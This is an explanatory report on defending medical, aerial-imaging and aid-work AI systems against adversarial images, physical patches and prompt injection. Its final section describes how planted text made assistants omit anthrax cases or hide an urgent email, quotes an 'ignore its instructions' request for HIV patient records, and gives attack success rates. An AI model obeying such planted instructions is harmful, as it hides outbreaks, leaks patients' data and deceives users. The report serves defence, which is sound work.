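Adversarial training lowers the vision-language model's accuracy by 2.66 percentage points on unaltered images and raises it by 56.2 points on attacked ones. If *p* is the share of images attacked, the gains equal the losses when 2.66 × (1 − *p*) = 56.2 × *p*, or when *p* is about 4.5%. Hardly any hospital could expect attackers to alter that many of its scans, so the training would cause more mistakes than it prevents. But this count treats all mistakes as equal, and an attacker will choose the ones that do the most damage. Adversarial training is easiest to justify for a model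 that reads images sent in by strangers with no doctor checking the result.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports that adversarial training made a model more robust without lowering its performance. The model's task was to detect faint objects in CT scans of a test dummy, which vary much less than scans of patients. As a side benefit, Yang and colleagues found that their adversarially trained classifiers relied more on the lungs and less on text labels in the corner of the X-ray, though they judged this only by eye, using heat maps of what influenced the classifiers.

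The main weakness of adversarial training is that developers can train only against attacks they know about. Yang and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on the same single-step attack, and Pramana and colleagues used projected gradient descent for both training and testing. Adversarial training raised one classifier's AUC on Pal and colleagues' redrawn images only from 0.44 to 0.54, compared with 0.80 on unaltered X-rays, even though three-quarters of the training sample was adversarial.

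It also takes longer. Pramana and colleagues needed 192 hours instead of 144 for each type of image, on 16 high-end processors. A company can afford that, but most aid agencies can't and would have to ask their supplier to do it.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee, which adversarial training doesn't. The model reads thousands of copies of the same scan, each with different random noise, and the most common answer wins. A small change to the scan can shift only some of the votes. The vote cannot change if the total size of the attacker's change is below

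*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is a cautious estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, *p*_B is the same for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The total size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the vote is 90% to 10%. Then *R* is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. For a change spread evenly over 50,176 pixels, the guarantee covers up to 0.0014 per pixel, a seventh of the 0.01 in the linear example. Even if 100,000 copies all gave the same answer, *R* would be only about 0.95, or 0.004 per pixel. Adding more noise would extend the guarantee but also hide faint signs of disease.

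A larger guarantee isn't always desirable, because it covers any change smaller than *R*, whether the cause is an attacker or a small tumour. A faint nodule that covers 10 × 10 pixels and is 0.03 brighter than its surroundings is a change of total size √100 × 0.03 = 0.3. If the model calls a clear scan normal with an *R* of 0.32, it is also guaranteed to call the scan normal when the nodule is there.

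The guarantee also has a very small chance of being false, because the model estimates the vote from a sample. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the rate of false guarantees below 0.1%, but describes even this as too high for security-critical uses and proposes models whose structure gives an absolute guarantee. For a diagnostic model that already misreads several percent of ordinary scans, a rate of 0.1% seems a minor problem.

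Computing time is a bigger problem. Smoothing typically takes tens of thousands of readings per image. If one reading takes a hundredth of a second, 20,000 take more than three minutes, and a hospital with 200 scans a day would need about 11 hours of computing. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, cut the computing needed nearly tenfold and ran their method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer that costs less than many phones. They tested it on everyday photographs, not scans.

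Vision-language models are harder to protect with randomized smoothing. The method was designed for models that choose from a fixed list of labels, but vision-language models write text, and two differently worded reports can mean the same thing (*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, 2025). Pramana and colleagues included smoothing in their design but reported no guarantees from it, because it still takes too much computation for large models.

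*Position* (2025) argues that guarantees of this kind do not yet make a model secure. In Mirsky and colleagues' attack, for example, someone who draws a tumour into a scan has no reason to keep the change below *R*, and a model that then reports a tumour is working as intended.

### Filters, signatures and second readings

Filtering each image before the model reads it is easy but gives weak protection. Pal and colleagues tried blurring and JPEG compression, which should remove fine-grained noise. On their redrawn images, blurring raised the model's AUC from 0.444 to 0.458, and compression raised it to 0.465. Filters designed for a specific attack may do better. Blanking everything outside the region of interest would remove Ghosh and colleagues' changes, but an attacker could respond by altering that region too.

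Software can also check for signs of an attack, such as the model's answer changing when the image is shifted slightly. Hirano and colleagues caution that altered images are hard to detect, and since real attacks are rare, most alerts would be false alarms.

A digital signature can reveal that an image was changed without anyone having to recognise the attack. If the scanner signs each image as it creates it, the model and the radiologist's screen can reject any image that fails the signature check, whatever method the attacker used. Signing would have exposed any changes made by the device on the CT scanner's cable, but not changes that malware makes before the scanner's computer signs the image.

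Checking a signature takes almost no computing, but introducing signatures can be expensive. Mirsky and colleagues found that hospitals often left their scans unencrypted because old scanners and databases didn't support encryption, and the same equipment may not support signatures. Hospitals also resize and compress images for legitimate reasons, which breaks the signature, so they have to keep the signed original and make working copies from it. Any hospital that encrypts its scans should check its network traffic, because in the test the scans on one nominally encrypted connection were readable.

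A second reading by a radiologist helps protect against gradient attacks, which are designed to change the model's answer without changing how a human reads the image. A doctor who examines the image before seeing the model's answer should catch most of these attacks, but one who sees the answer first may simply agree with it. Many places use these models because they have too few radiologists, so they will find it hard to provide second readings.

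Rereading a random sample of scans is a reasonable compromise against an attack that targets all patients. If a hospital takes 200 scans a day and a radiologist rereads ten at random, a universal pattern that corrupts 86% of the results will almost certainly show up on the first day. But if the attacker alters a single patient's scan, the sample has only a 5% chance of including it. The radiologist should therefore also read every scan that will be used to decide on surgery, isolation or discharge.

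The warned radiologists' results show that neither kind of reading is much use against a tumour expertly added to or erased from a scan. When a serious decision depends on a scan without a valid signature, the safest check is new evidence from the patient, such as a laboratory test or a repeat scan on another machine.

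## Protecting models that read aerial and drone images

An attacker can fool a model that reads drone images by painting a truck, whereas fooling a model that reads medical scans usually requires getting into the hospital's network. Encryption and digital signatures don't help against the painted truck, because the camera records it accurately.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

In a digital attack, the attacker sets the exact value of every pixel, but in a physical attack the pattern has to still work after it is printed and photographed. Printers can't reproduce many of the vivid colours on a screen. Sun and shade change the colours again, and a square pattern looks narrower from an angle.

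Distance removes fine detail, because each pixel of an aerial image averages everything within a small square of ground. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate how many of a pattern's dots fall within the width of one pixel:

ρ = *R* × *g* / *s*

Here *R* is the number of dots along one side of the pattern, *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and *s* is the width of the pattern. Their pattern was 2 metres wide with 256 dots along each side, and each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so ρ was about 7. The pattern was only 36 pixels wide in the image, and would be 18 pixels wide from twice the height.

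Attackers compensate by testing each version of a pattern under many simulated combinations of angle, size, light and printing error, then adjusting it to do well on average. This weakens the pattern's effect in any one image. Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate printable pattern to each of 24 aerial images, and all 24 patterns fooled SegFormer-B0, a model that labels each pixel of an image. A single printable pattern meant for all vehicles fooled it on only 42% of the same images. An attacker can't reprint the pattern for every photograph, so 42% is the more realistic figure.

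### Two studies of patches on vehicles

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, an older but widely used detector that they had trained further to find cars from above. They used white-box access to design adversarial patches that would lower the detector's confidence that it had found an object. They compared a patch on the car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car.

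On digital images, strips on three sides of the car worked best. They cut the detection score by 85.51% on average, compared with 72.59% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better. From the height of a ten-storey building, it cut the score by 66% to 80%, while the strips cut it by 57% in one test and only 25% in another. Woo and Lee's explanation is that the strips have to lie exactly where the attacker planned, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

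The roof patch was less reliable from a drone at 60 metres, where it cut the detector's score to 21% of its normal level in one test but only to 75% in another. The patch hides a car only if the score falls below the detector's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would be missed at 34% of that score (0.31) but still detected at 75% (about 0.67). Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

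Shrestha and colleagues worked mostly with simulated images but put tighter limits on the attacker. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and allowed only the colours their printer had reproduced, which were about 46% less vivid than the ones requested. This made the pattern weaker against some models but stronger against three of the six they had trained to label every pixel. Neither the less vivid colours nor the smaller number of colours explained the improvement in the team's tests. Operators therefore can't rely on the limits of printing to protect them.

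For the physical test, the team stuck small printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed the models from close up, so that each took up as much of the picture as a real vehicle would from 21 to 49 metres. In all 21 pairs of photographs, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal. With no successes in 21 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

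If the decal really worked 13.3% of the time, it would still have a 5% chance of failing 21 times in a row. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the test can't show that the decals work any worse in reality. The true upper bound is probably higher than 13.3%, because the photographs came from only seven camera positions and pictures from the same position tend to give the same result. Counting each position once raises the bound to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying their result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

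They see Woo and Lee's results as consistent with an earlier paper by Hartnett and colleagues (2022), *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, which found printed patches much harder to use from above than in previous settings and suggested that the real threat may be lower than others had thought. That is fair for the strips but less so for the roof patch, which cut the score by 73% on digital images and by 66–80% from the building, although Woo and Lee calculated the two figures slightly differently.

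### Why a test needs a harmless patch

Anything that covers part of a car can make it harder to recognise. To measure how much of an attack's success comes from the patch's design, researchers need a control patch of the same size that wasn't designed to fool a model. The table shows results on digital images. Shrestha and colleagues counted only vehicles that the model found without a patch, so their figures start at zero.

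| Test | Measure | No patch | Control patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, roof patch | Detection accuracy | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Woo and Lee, strips on three sides | Detection accuracy | 56.2% | 27.3% | 7.5% |
| Shrestha and colleagues, FCOS detector | Vehicles missed | 0% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Shrestha and colleagues, DeepLabv3-R101 pixel-labelling model | Vehicles missed | 0% | 17.3% | 76.8% |

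The control shows that almost any object on the roof would have worked nearly as well against FCOS as the attack pattern, which succeeded about one time in twenty. Without the control, that result would look like a weak attack. The attack on DeepLabv3-R101, by contrast, clearly depends on the pattern.

Woo and Lee conclude that their designed patterns, not the mere presence of a patch, caused most of the drop in performance. This holds for the detection score, but a random roof patch accounts for 36 of the 50 percentage points of lost accuracy. They did not test a random patch outdoors, so some of the roof patch's success there may come from a sheet of paper 1.2 metres long hiding much of the roof.

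The difference affects what an operator should fix. A detector that misses cars with any large object on top will also miss cars carrying mattresses or covered in snow, and it needs more varied training images. Software that searches for adversarial patches wouldn't solve that problem.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Photographs of Russian military trucks covered in black and white paint began to appear in late May 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a report from 30 May. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two patterns, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels. Ukraine had stepped up attacks on supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front, using drones such as the Hornet. According to RFE/RL, an operator reportedly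 selects an object that AI may have flagged, and the Hornet then carries out the attack.

The paint on the trucks is documented, but its purpose is inferred. Pro-Russian bloggers and outside experts agree that it is probably an attempt to confuse AI. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes trucks look different from the images a model learned from. The stripes only have to be unfamiliar, unlike an adversarial patch, which exploits the calculations of a particular model. Someone with a drone's stolen vision software, such as the Russian-linked group that Anthropic described, could try to design a more precise pattern.

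Nobody outside the two armies seems to know whether the stripes work. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Ukrainian drone commander Mykola Kolesnyk says the paint won't save the trucks. Kolesnyk has an interest in saying so and gives no figures, but one of the Russian bloggers also doubts that the paint will fool modern drones. Videos of burning striped trucks wouldn't settle the question, because they leave out any trucks the drones failed to detect. A fair test would compare how often the same type of drone detects striped and ordinary trucks on the same roads.

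Even if the stripes work, they may not work for long. Humphreys expects developers to retrain their models on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which the Russians can change the pattern and the cycle starts again. Developers can retrain faster by adding stripes to existing pictures of trucks instead of waiting for new photographs. They could also add random patterns so the model learns to rely more on shape, but TWZ notes that it is unclear how hard it would be to prepare for endless new designs.

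The paint could also backfire. It makes a truck more conspicuous to people, and TWZ suggests that a drone could learn to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

### Tyres and decoys

Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of its bombers in about August 2023. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many vision models struggle to recognise a plane with tyres on its wings. This is better evidence than anyone has offered for the stripes, because Moore worked with such systems. But Moore described no tests and did not say that the tyres had made a missile miss a bomber.

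Decoys make something worthless look like a target, instead of making a real target unrecognisable as stripes and tyres are meant to. US Army officers Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison describe in a Modern War Institute article how Ukraine builds copies of its Patriot air defence systems from painted wood, metal and broken equipment. The copies don't have to be perfect, because jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheaper drones that send low-resolution video. A crew stays nearby to move the fake launchers and, after a strike, pretends to deal with the damage. By the time analysts notice the deception, the real unit has had time to fire or move.

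As evidence that this works, Alexander and Burlison point out that Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. These claims fit their explanation, but they would also fit ordinary exaggeration by Russian officials.

A person can usually recognize a striped truck, so human review helps when stripes fool the model. Decoys also fool people, so a second person watching the same video may not catch the mistake. Evidence of another kind, such as heat from a generator or signals from a radar, is a better check, but it can also mislead. Real Patriot crews limit their transmissions to avoid detection, so a lack of signals doesn't prove that a launcher is fake.

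### Damage assessment and aid planning

People may also want to deceive systems that assess damage from satellite images. An army might want to hide the damage it did to a hospital, and a local official might want to exaggerate damage to attract more aid. But there is little direct evidence on whether a printed pattern could do either. Woo and Lee mention disaster response as a use of aerial images, but both 2026 studies tested only vehicles, from real or simulated heights of at most about 60 metres. To fool SKAI, a pattern would have to hide the change between satellite images taken before and after a disaster.

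The pattern's size would be another obstacle. In the sharpest commercial satellite images, a pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a pattern would have to be nearly 11 metres wide, about the size of a house roof, to span the same 36 pixels as the 2-metre decal. Anyone able to cover a whole roof could use a plain tarpaulin instead, which would also hide the hole from human analysts. Aid agencies hand out plastic sheeting to cover damaged roofs, so a model that classifies covered roofs as intact could underestimate need even without an attack.

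Digital tampering seems a more serious possibility. Shrestha and colleagues cite an attack by Bai and colleagues that made a model misread one chosen type of object in aerial or satellite images while keeping its accuracy on other types within 2% of normal. If that type were destroyed buildings, a check of overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. But the attacker would have to change the image after the satellite took it, so a signature from the satellite operator would expose the change.

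Aid planners can partly protect themselves by being careful about what they use the results for. Suppose a model finds 2,000 destroyed buildings in a town, and someone hides 40 more on a single street. The total is only about 2% too low, so the agency still orders nearly the right number of tents. But if it uses the same map to decide where to deliver them, that street may get none. Someone could also put up empty tents as decoys to inflate an estimate of how many people live in a camp, and only someone on the ground could tell that nobody was inside.

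### A different model or a different angle

A pattern that fools one model may not fool another, so operators can run two and investigate when the results differ. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes patterned clothing that, in digital tests, hid people from its intended detector 93% of the time but from YOLOv3 only 40% of the time. If an operator had run both, the clothing could have evaded both at most 40% of the time. But it also fooled two other detectors about 96% of the time, and adding either of those might have helped very little. Operators therefore have to test the specific combination of models they plan to use.

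Looking again from a different position can also help, but flying closer may make the attack more effective. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, when the camera pointed almost straight down, the roof patch fooled SegFormer-B0 3.6% of the time from 50–63 metres and 69.1% of the time from 19–30 metres, where the camera could resolve more of the pattern. Across all heights, the patch's success rate was 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical and zero when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical. A drone crew that suspects a roof patch should therefore change the angle before reducing the height, though this won't defeat paint that covers the whole vehicle.

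Woo and Lee also suggest comparing successive video frames, since a vehicle that vanishes and reappears deserves a closer look. This is less useful if the patch hides the vehicle in every frame. In their moving-car tests, the roof patch kept the average score at 29–34% of normal.

### Combining sensors

A thermal camera records heat, which ordinary paint hardly changes. Painted stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on thermal images, according to Branka Marijan, a military technology researcher, in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (France 24, 2026, republished by Modern Ghana). In the same article, Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says much depends on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint also reduces heat.

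The choice of how to combine them affects safety as well as accuracy. The table uses invented figures for two models, one for each type of camera, and assumes that the models make mistakes independently.

| Rule for flagging a vehicle | Striped military trucks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera alone | 40% | 1% |
| Thermal camera alone | 80% | 5% |
| Either camera | 88% | 6% |
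| Both cameras | 32% | 0.05% |

Suppose 20 striped trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles use a road. If the system flags a vehicle when either camera does, it flags about 18 trucks and 60 civilian vehicles. If both cameras have to agree, it flags six trucks and, about half the time, one civilian vehicle. The looser rule suits a search for damaged buildings, where an analyst can check a false alarm in a minute. For a weapon, the stricter rule is much safer, although it misses more trucks. In practice the cameras' mistakes won't be fully independent, because a civilian truck of the same make as a military one looks similar to both.

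Thermal cameras also have a serious drawback. If paint doesn't show up in a thermal image, a red cross painted on an ambulance won't either. A drone that switches to thermal images to defeat camouflage therefore still needs an ordinary camera to look for protective signs.

### Unfamiliar objects and fast retraining

A standard detector can only give an object a label it has learned or treat it as background, so developers can add a check for unfamiliar objects. The model turns each part of an image into a list of numbers, and software measures how far that list is from those of the nearest training examples. The software can then flag anything further away than 99% of ordinary objects. If a drone films 2,000 ordinary vehicles a day, this produces about 20 false flags, which a person can review. The first snowfall might produce hundreds, because snow makes ordinary vehicles look less like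 the training examples.

The check has to cover the whole image, not just the objects the detector finds, because patches like Woo and Lee's work by stopping the detector from finding an object. It is unlikely to catch a good decoy, which is designed to look familiar. Operators also have to decide in advance how to respond when the check flags an image. A person should review the image, and a weapon should never treat a vehicle as hostile just because the model can't identify it.

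Other software looks for the patch itself and removes it. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that printable patterns may be harder to find, because they contain less of the fine texture that some detectors look for, but they didn't test any defences. Woo and Lee recommend that developers who use adversarial training include realistic patches on and around vehicles, not just tiny changes to pixels.

Retraining a model quickly helps against new paint but can endanger civilians. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military. This is a danger in Ukraine, where civilian and military vehicles share the roads.

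Retraining on battlefield images also lets the enemy choose some of the training data. If drones learn that stripes indicate a military truck, the other side can paint stripes on wrecks to waste drones, or on a civilian bus to provoke an attack on civilians. TWZ's idea of searching for the pattern is therefore risky unless the model also has to recognise the vehicle underneath.

Before releasing a retrained model, developers should test it on images of civilian vehicles, including buses, ambulances and vans with large logos. The formula that gave the 0.133 bound shows that they need about 3,000 independent images, with no false flags, to be 95% confident that the model wrongly flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in a thousand. A team in a hurry might have only a few dozen images, which is far too few to support that conclusion.

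### What human confirmation can catch

A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. Some experts suggest that the Hornet drone can find and attack targets on its own, but the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reports that remote operators still fly battlefield drones. Both could be true, because operators may not let a drone do everything it can.

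Requiring an operator to confirm the target works best when the operator can still stop the attack in its last seconds. Footage from January 2024, described in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn away just before impact and hit a pile of debris. Approving the target beforehand could not have prevented that error. When jamming might cut the video link, commanders can limit the damage by launching such drones only where they expect no civilians near the target.

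An operator who reviews only the vehicles an AI model has flagged can reject a school bus flagged by mistake, but won't see a truck the model missed. Aid agencies have the same problem if they review only the buildings a model has labelled damaged. An analyst should also check a few buildings labelled intact on every street, not just a random sample from the whole town. Where possible, a local contact should photograph some of these from the ground, because a building can lose its walls while its roof looks undamaged from above.

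## Securing language-model assistants that read untrusted text

An attacker can fool a language model with text alone. Prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction planted in its input, threatens any assistant that reads text its operator didn't write.

In medicine, language models already summarise patient records, check the safety of medicines, draft instructions for patients and help with early triage, according to *MPIB* (2026), a set of tests for medical prompt injection. Many look up passages in a hospital's own documents before answering. WHO plans to have EIOS summarise clusters of news articles, and the International Rescue Committee has piloted assistants for answering refugees' questions. Aid staff can use a language model to search a database in plain words. The US military's Maven system reportedly includes Anthropic's Claude, according to *AI Decision Support Systems*,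 a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

When someone asks an assistant to summarise a report, a program joins the developer's instructions, the request and the report into one long sequence of tokens. The model then calculates

P(next token | all tokens so far)

for every possible next token, adds a likely one to the sequence and repeats. Every token can affect the result, whoever wrote it. Developers put markers around each part and train the model to give their own instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction.

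Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, a web form's surname box and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database can never run the surname as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still called it an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

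Part of the difficulty is that a report is supposed to influence its own summary. Health reports also contain many genuine instructions, such as for patients' contacts to stay at home for 21 days. A model that ignored everything that looked like an order would omit some of the most useful information.

### A planted notice and a missed outbreak

Suppose the outbreak-alert service replaces its scoring model with a language-model assistant. Every evening the assistant summarises each district's reports and rates the risk as low, medium or high. The two analysts read only the districts rated medium or high.

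1. The cattle trader posts a notice of market prices on a community website that the service collects from. Below the prices is a line of white text on a white background. It tells automated readers that vets have blamed the district's cattle deaths on drought and that summaries should describe them that way.
2. On the same day, the service collects a farmer's post about nine dead cows and a clinic's note about three patients with black sores, a sign of anthrax.
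3. The program puts all three texts into one prompt and asks for a summary and a rating.
4. The model follows the planted line. It writes that drought has killed some livestock, leaves out the patients and rates the risk as low.
5. No analyst opens the district's file, so no health officer receives an alert.

The trader didn't break into anything, and the farmer's and clinic's reports are still in the database. The attack worked because the program mixed texts from different sources in one prompt. If the model had summarised each report separately, the planted line could have spoiled only the summary of the market notice. The service also used the model's rating to decide whether a person saw the reports. A simple rule that sends every clinic report of black sores to an analyst, whatever the rating, would have caught the outbreak.

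*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which contestants carried out a similar attack on an email assistant. A user asked the assistant to check for urgent messages. A fake marketing email contained instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user saw what looked like a normal summary.

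*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists images, file metadata and invisible characters as other places where attackers can hide instructions. The alert service accepts photographs of clinic registers, so its operator must also treat the writing in those photographs as untrusted text.

### When the assistant can act

Planted text can do more damage when the assistant has tools, such as database search or messaging. In the table, the outbreak assistant gains one permission at a time.

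| Permission | What planted text could cause |
|---|---|
| Summarise public reports | A misleading summary |
| Search patient records | Patients' names in a summary that many people read |
| Send messages | A list of patients sent to the attacker, or a false alert to every health officer |
| Change records | A real alert closed and the reports behind it deleted |

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the assistant can use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. One email with a hidden instruction, sent to a thousand inboxes, could affect every agent that summarises it.

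Users can also attack an assistant directly. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of someone who tells a hospital's assistant to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. The safest place to stop this is the database, which can block access to any record the user has no right to see. An assistant for refugees should likewise be able to open only the file of the refugee it is talking to.

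Criminals have started planting instructions for AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. There seems to be no public report of an attack like this on an assistant used in outbreak response or aid work, though staff who see only the finished summaries might not notice one.

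### How often the attacks work

The highest attack success rates come from medical tests. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They inserted text that promoted an unsafe treatment, sometimes with invented studies to support it. The models recommended the treatment in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 normal ones. The researchers also tried to make larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. They succeeded in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

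Lee and colleagues added their text to the patient's own message, as malware in a browser might, so the models had more reason to trust it than they would a line in a news story. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) is closer to the outbreak example because it tested text planted in industrial documents, for tasks such as classifying chemical hazards. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). Attacks that aimed to falsify the model's output succeeded most often, in 74–97% of trials depending on the task.

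Two public competitions tested whether people could manipulate AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Instructions planted in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions given directly to the model. Dziemian and colleagues set a harder task, in which contestants usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The 464 contestants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

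Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But the 3% success rate includes every failed experiment, and an attacker can experiment in private before planting anything.

Newer models do much better against known attacks. Anthropic reports that an attacker using a fixed set of attacks from such competitions had a 0.1% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the lowest success rate against another company's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

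But a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how well a model resists someone who keeps inventing new ones. Anthropic therefore also used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, the company that ran Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 programming scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade. The probes in the last column are filters that check incoming text for planted instructions.

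| Model, with reasoning switched on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked fairly safe until it faced a better attacker. The attack success rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios. But they show that a low rate means little without a description of the attacker.

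In the Fable 5.1 test, all the stronger attacker's successes came after a filter for cybersecurity requests had passed the work to an older model, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A separate filter passes some biology requests to Opus 5. An assistant that regularly reads about anthrax might trigger that filter often, so a health agency should find out which model will actually answer and test that one too.

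Success rates also don't measure harm. *MPIB* counts serious clinical harm separately because the usual rate can count a model that merely obeys a formatting instruction the same way as one that gives dangerous advice.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

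An attacker whose attempts each have an independent 2% chance of success has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If better training cut the success rate to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts would fall to about 10%, and the attacker would need around 2,000 attempts to get back to 87%. Software can post 2,000 notices in minutes.

Real attempts aren't independent. If they were, 200 attempts with a 2.68% chance of success each would almost certainly succeed at least once in every scenario, but the earlier version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in only 27 of 40. Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so a formula that assumes independence overstates the danger for a well-designed assistant and understates it for a poorly designed one.

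Repeated attempts also leave evidence. If 100 planted notices have a 2% success rate, about 98 fail, and all 100 stay in the service's collection for someone to find. David C recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs and any failed tool calls, because these may reveal an attacker who is still practising. Logging won't help if the attacker practises on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models tested.

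### Defences and what they cost in an emergency

Choosing a model trained to ignore planted instructions doesn't slow anyone down. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, resistance seemed to depend more on how the developer trained the model than on how capable it was. Models that anyone can download were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models. An aid agency that runs its own model to keep refugees' data in-house may therefore have to accept weaker resistance, although it also avoids depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

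Filters can block planted text before the model reads it. David C warns against simply blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, but says that clearly marking outside text as data can make attacks harder. Filters can also block genuine text by mistake. In *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of medical assistants made of several models, any patient record that either of two existing filters flagged received no answer. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of reports, a service that handles 650 a day loses six or seven genuine reports a day, or 65 a day in a tenfold surge.

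If a filter removes every page that contains a planted instruction, an attacker could suppress a true story by posting an obvious instruction in the comments below it. The service should therefore send flagged pages to an analyst instead of discarding them. Reviewing them takes time, but a page that someone has tampered with may be the most important one to read.

Least privilege means giving an assistant only the permissions its current task requires. David C relays a simple version of the rule: when a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to what that person would have. A stranger can submit a report to the alert service but can't open patient records or send alerts, so an assistant reading a stranger's report shouldn't be able to either. Under this rule, analysts have to look up the records themselves, which might take a minute or two per case. In a crisis, managers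 will want to widen the assistant's permissions to save that time. If they do, the extra permissions should expire automatically at the end of the shift, because nobody is likely to remember to remove them.

Developers can also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. In this design, one model reads a report but has no tools and can only fill in a form with a disease and a village, each chosen from a list, and a number of cases. Ordinary software checks the form, and a second part of the system, which never sees the report, decides what to do. Planted text can still make the first model enter a false number, but it can't add a new action, such as emailing a list of patients.

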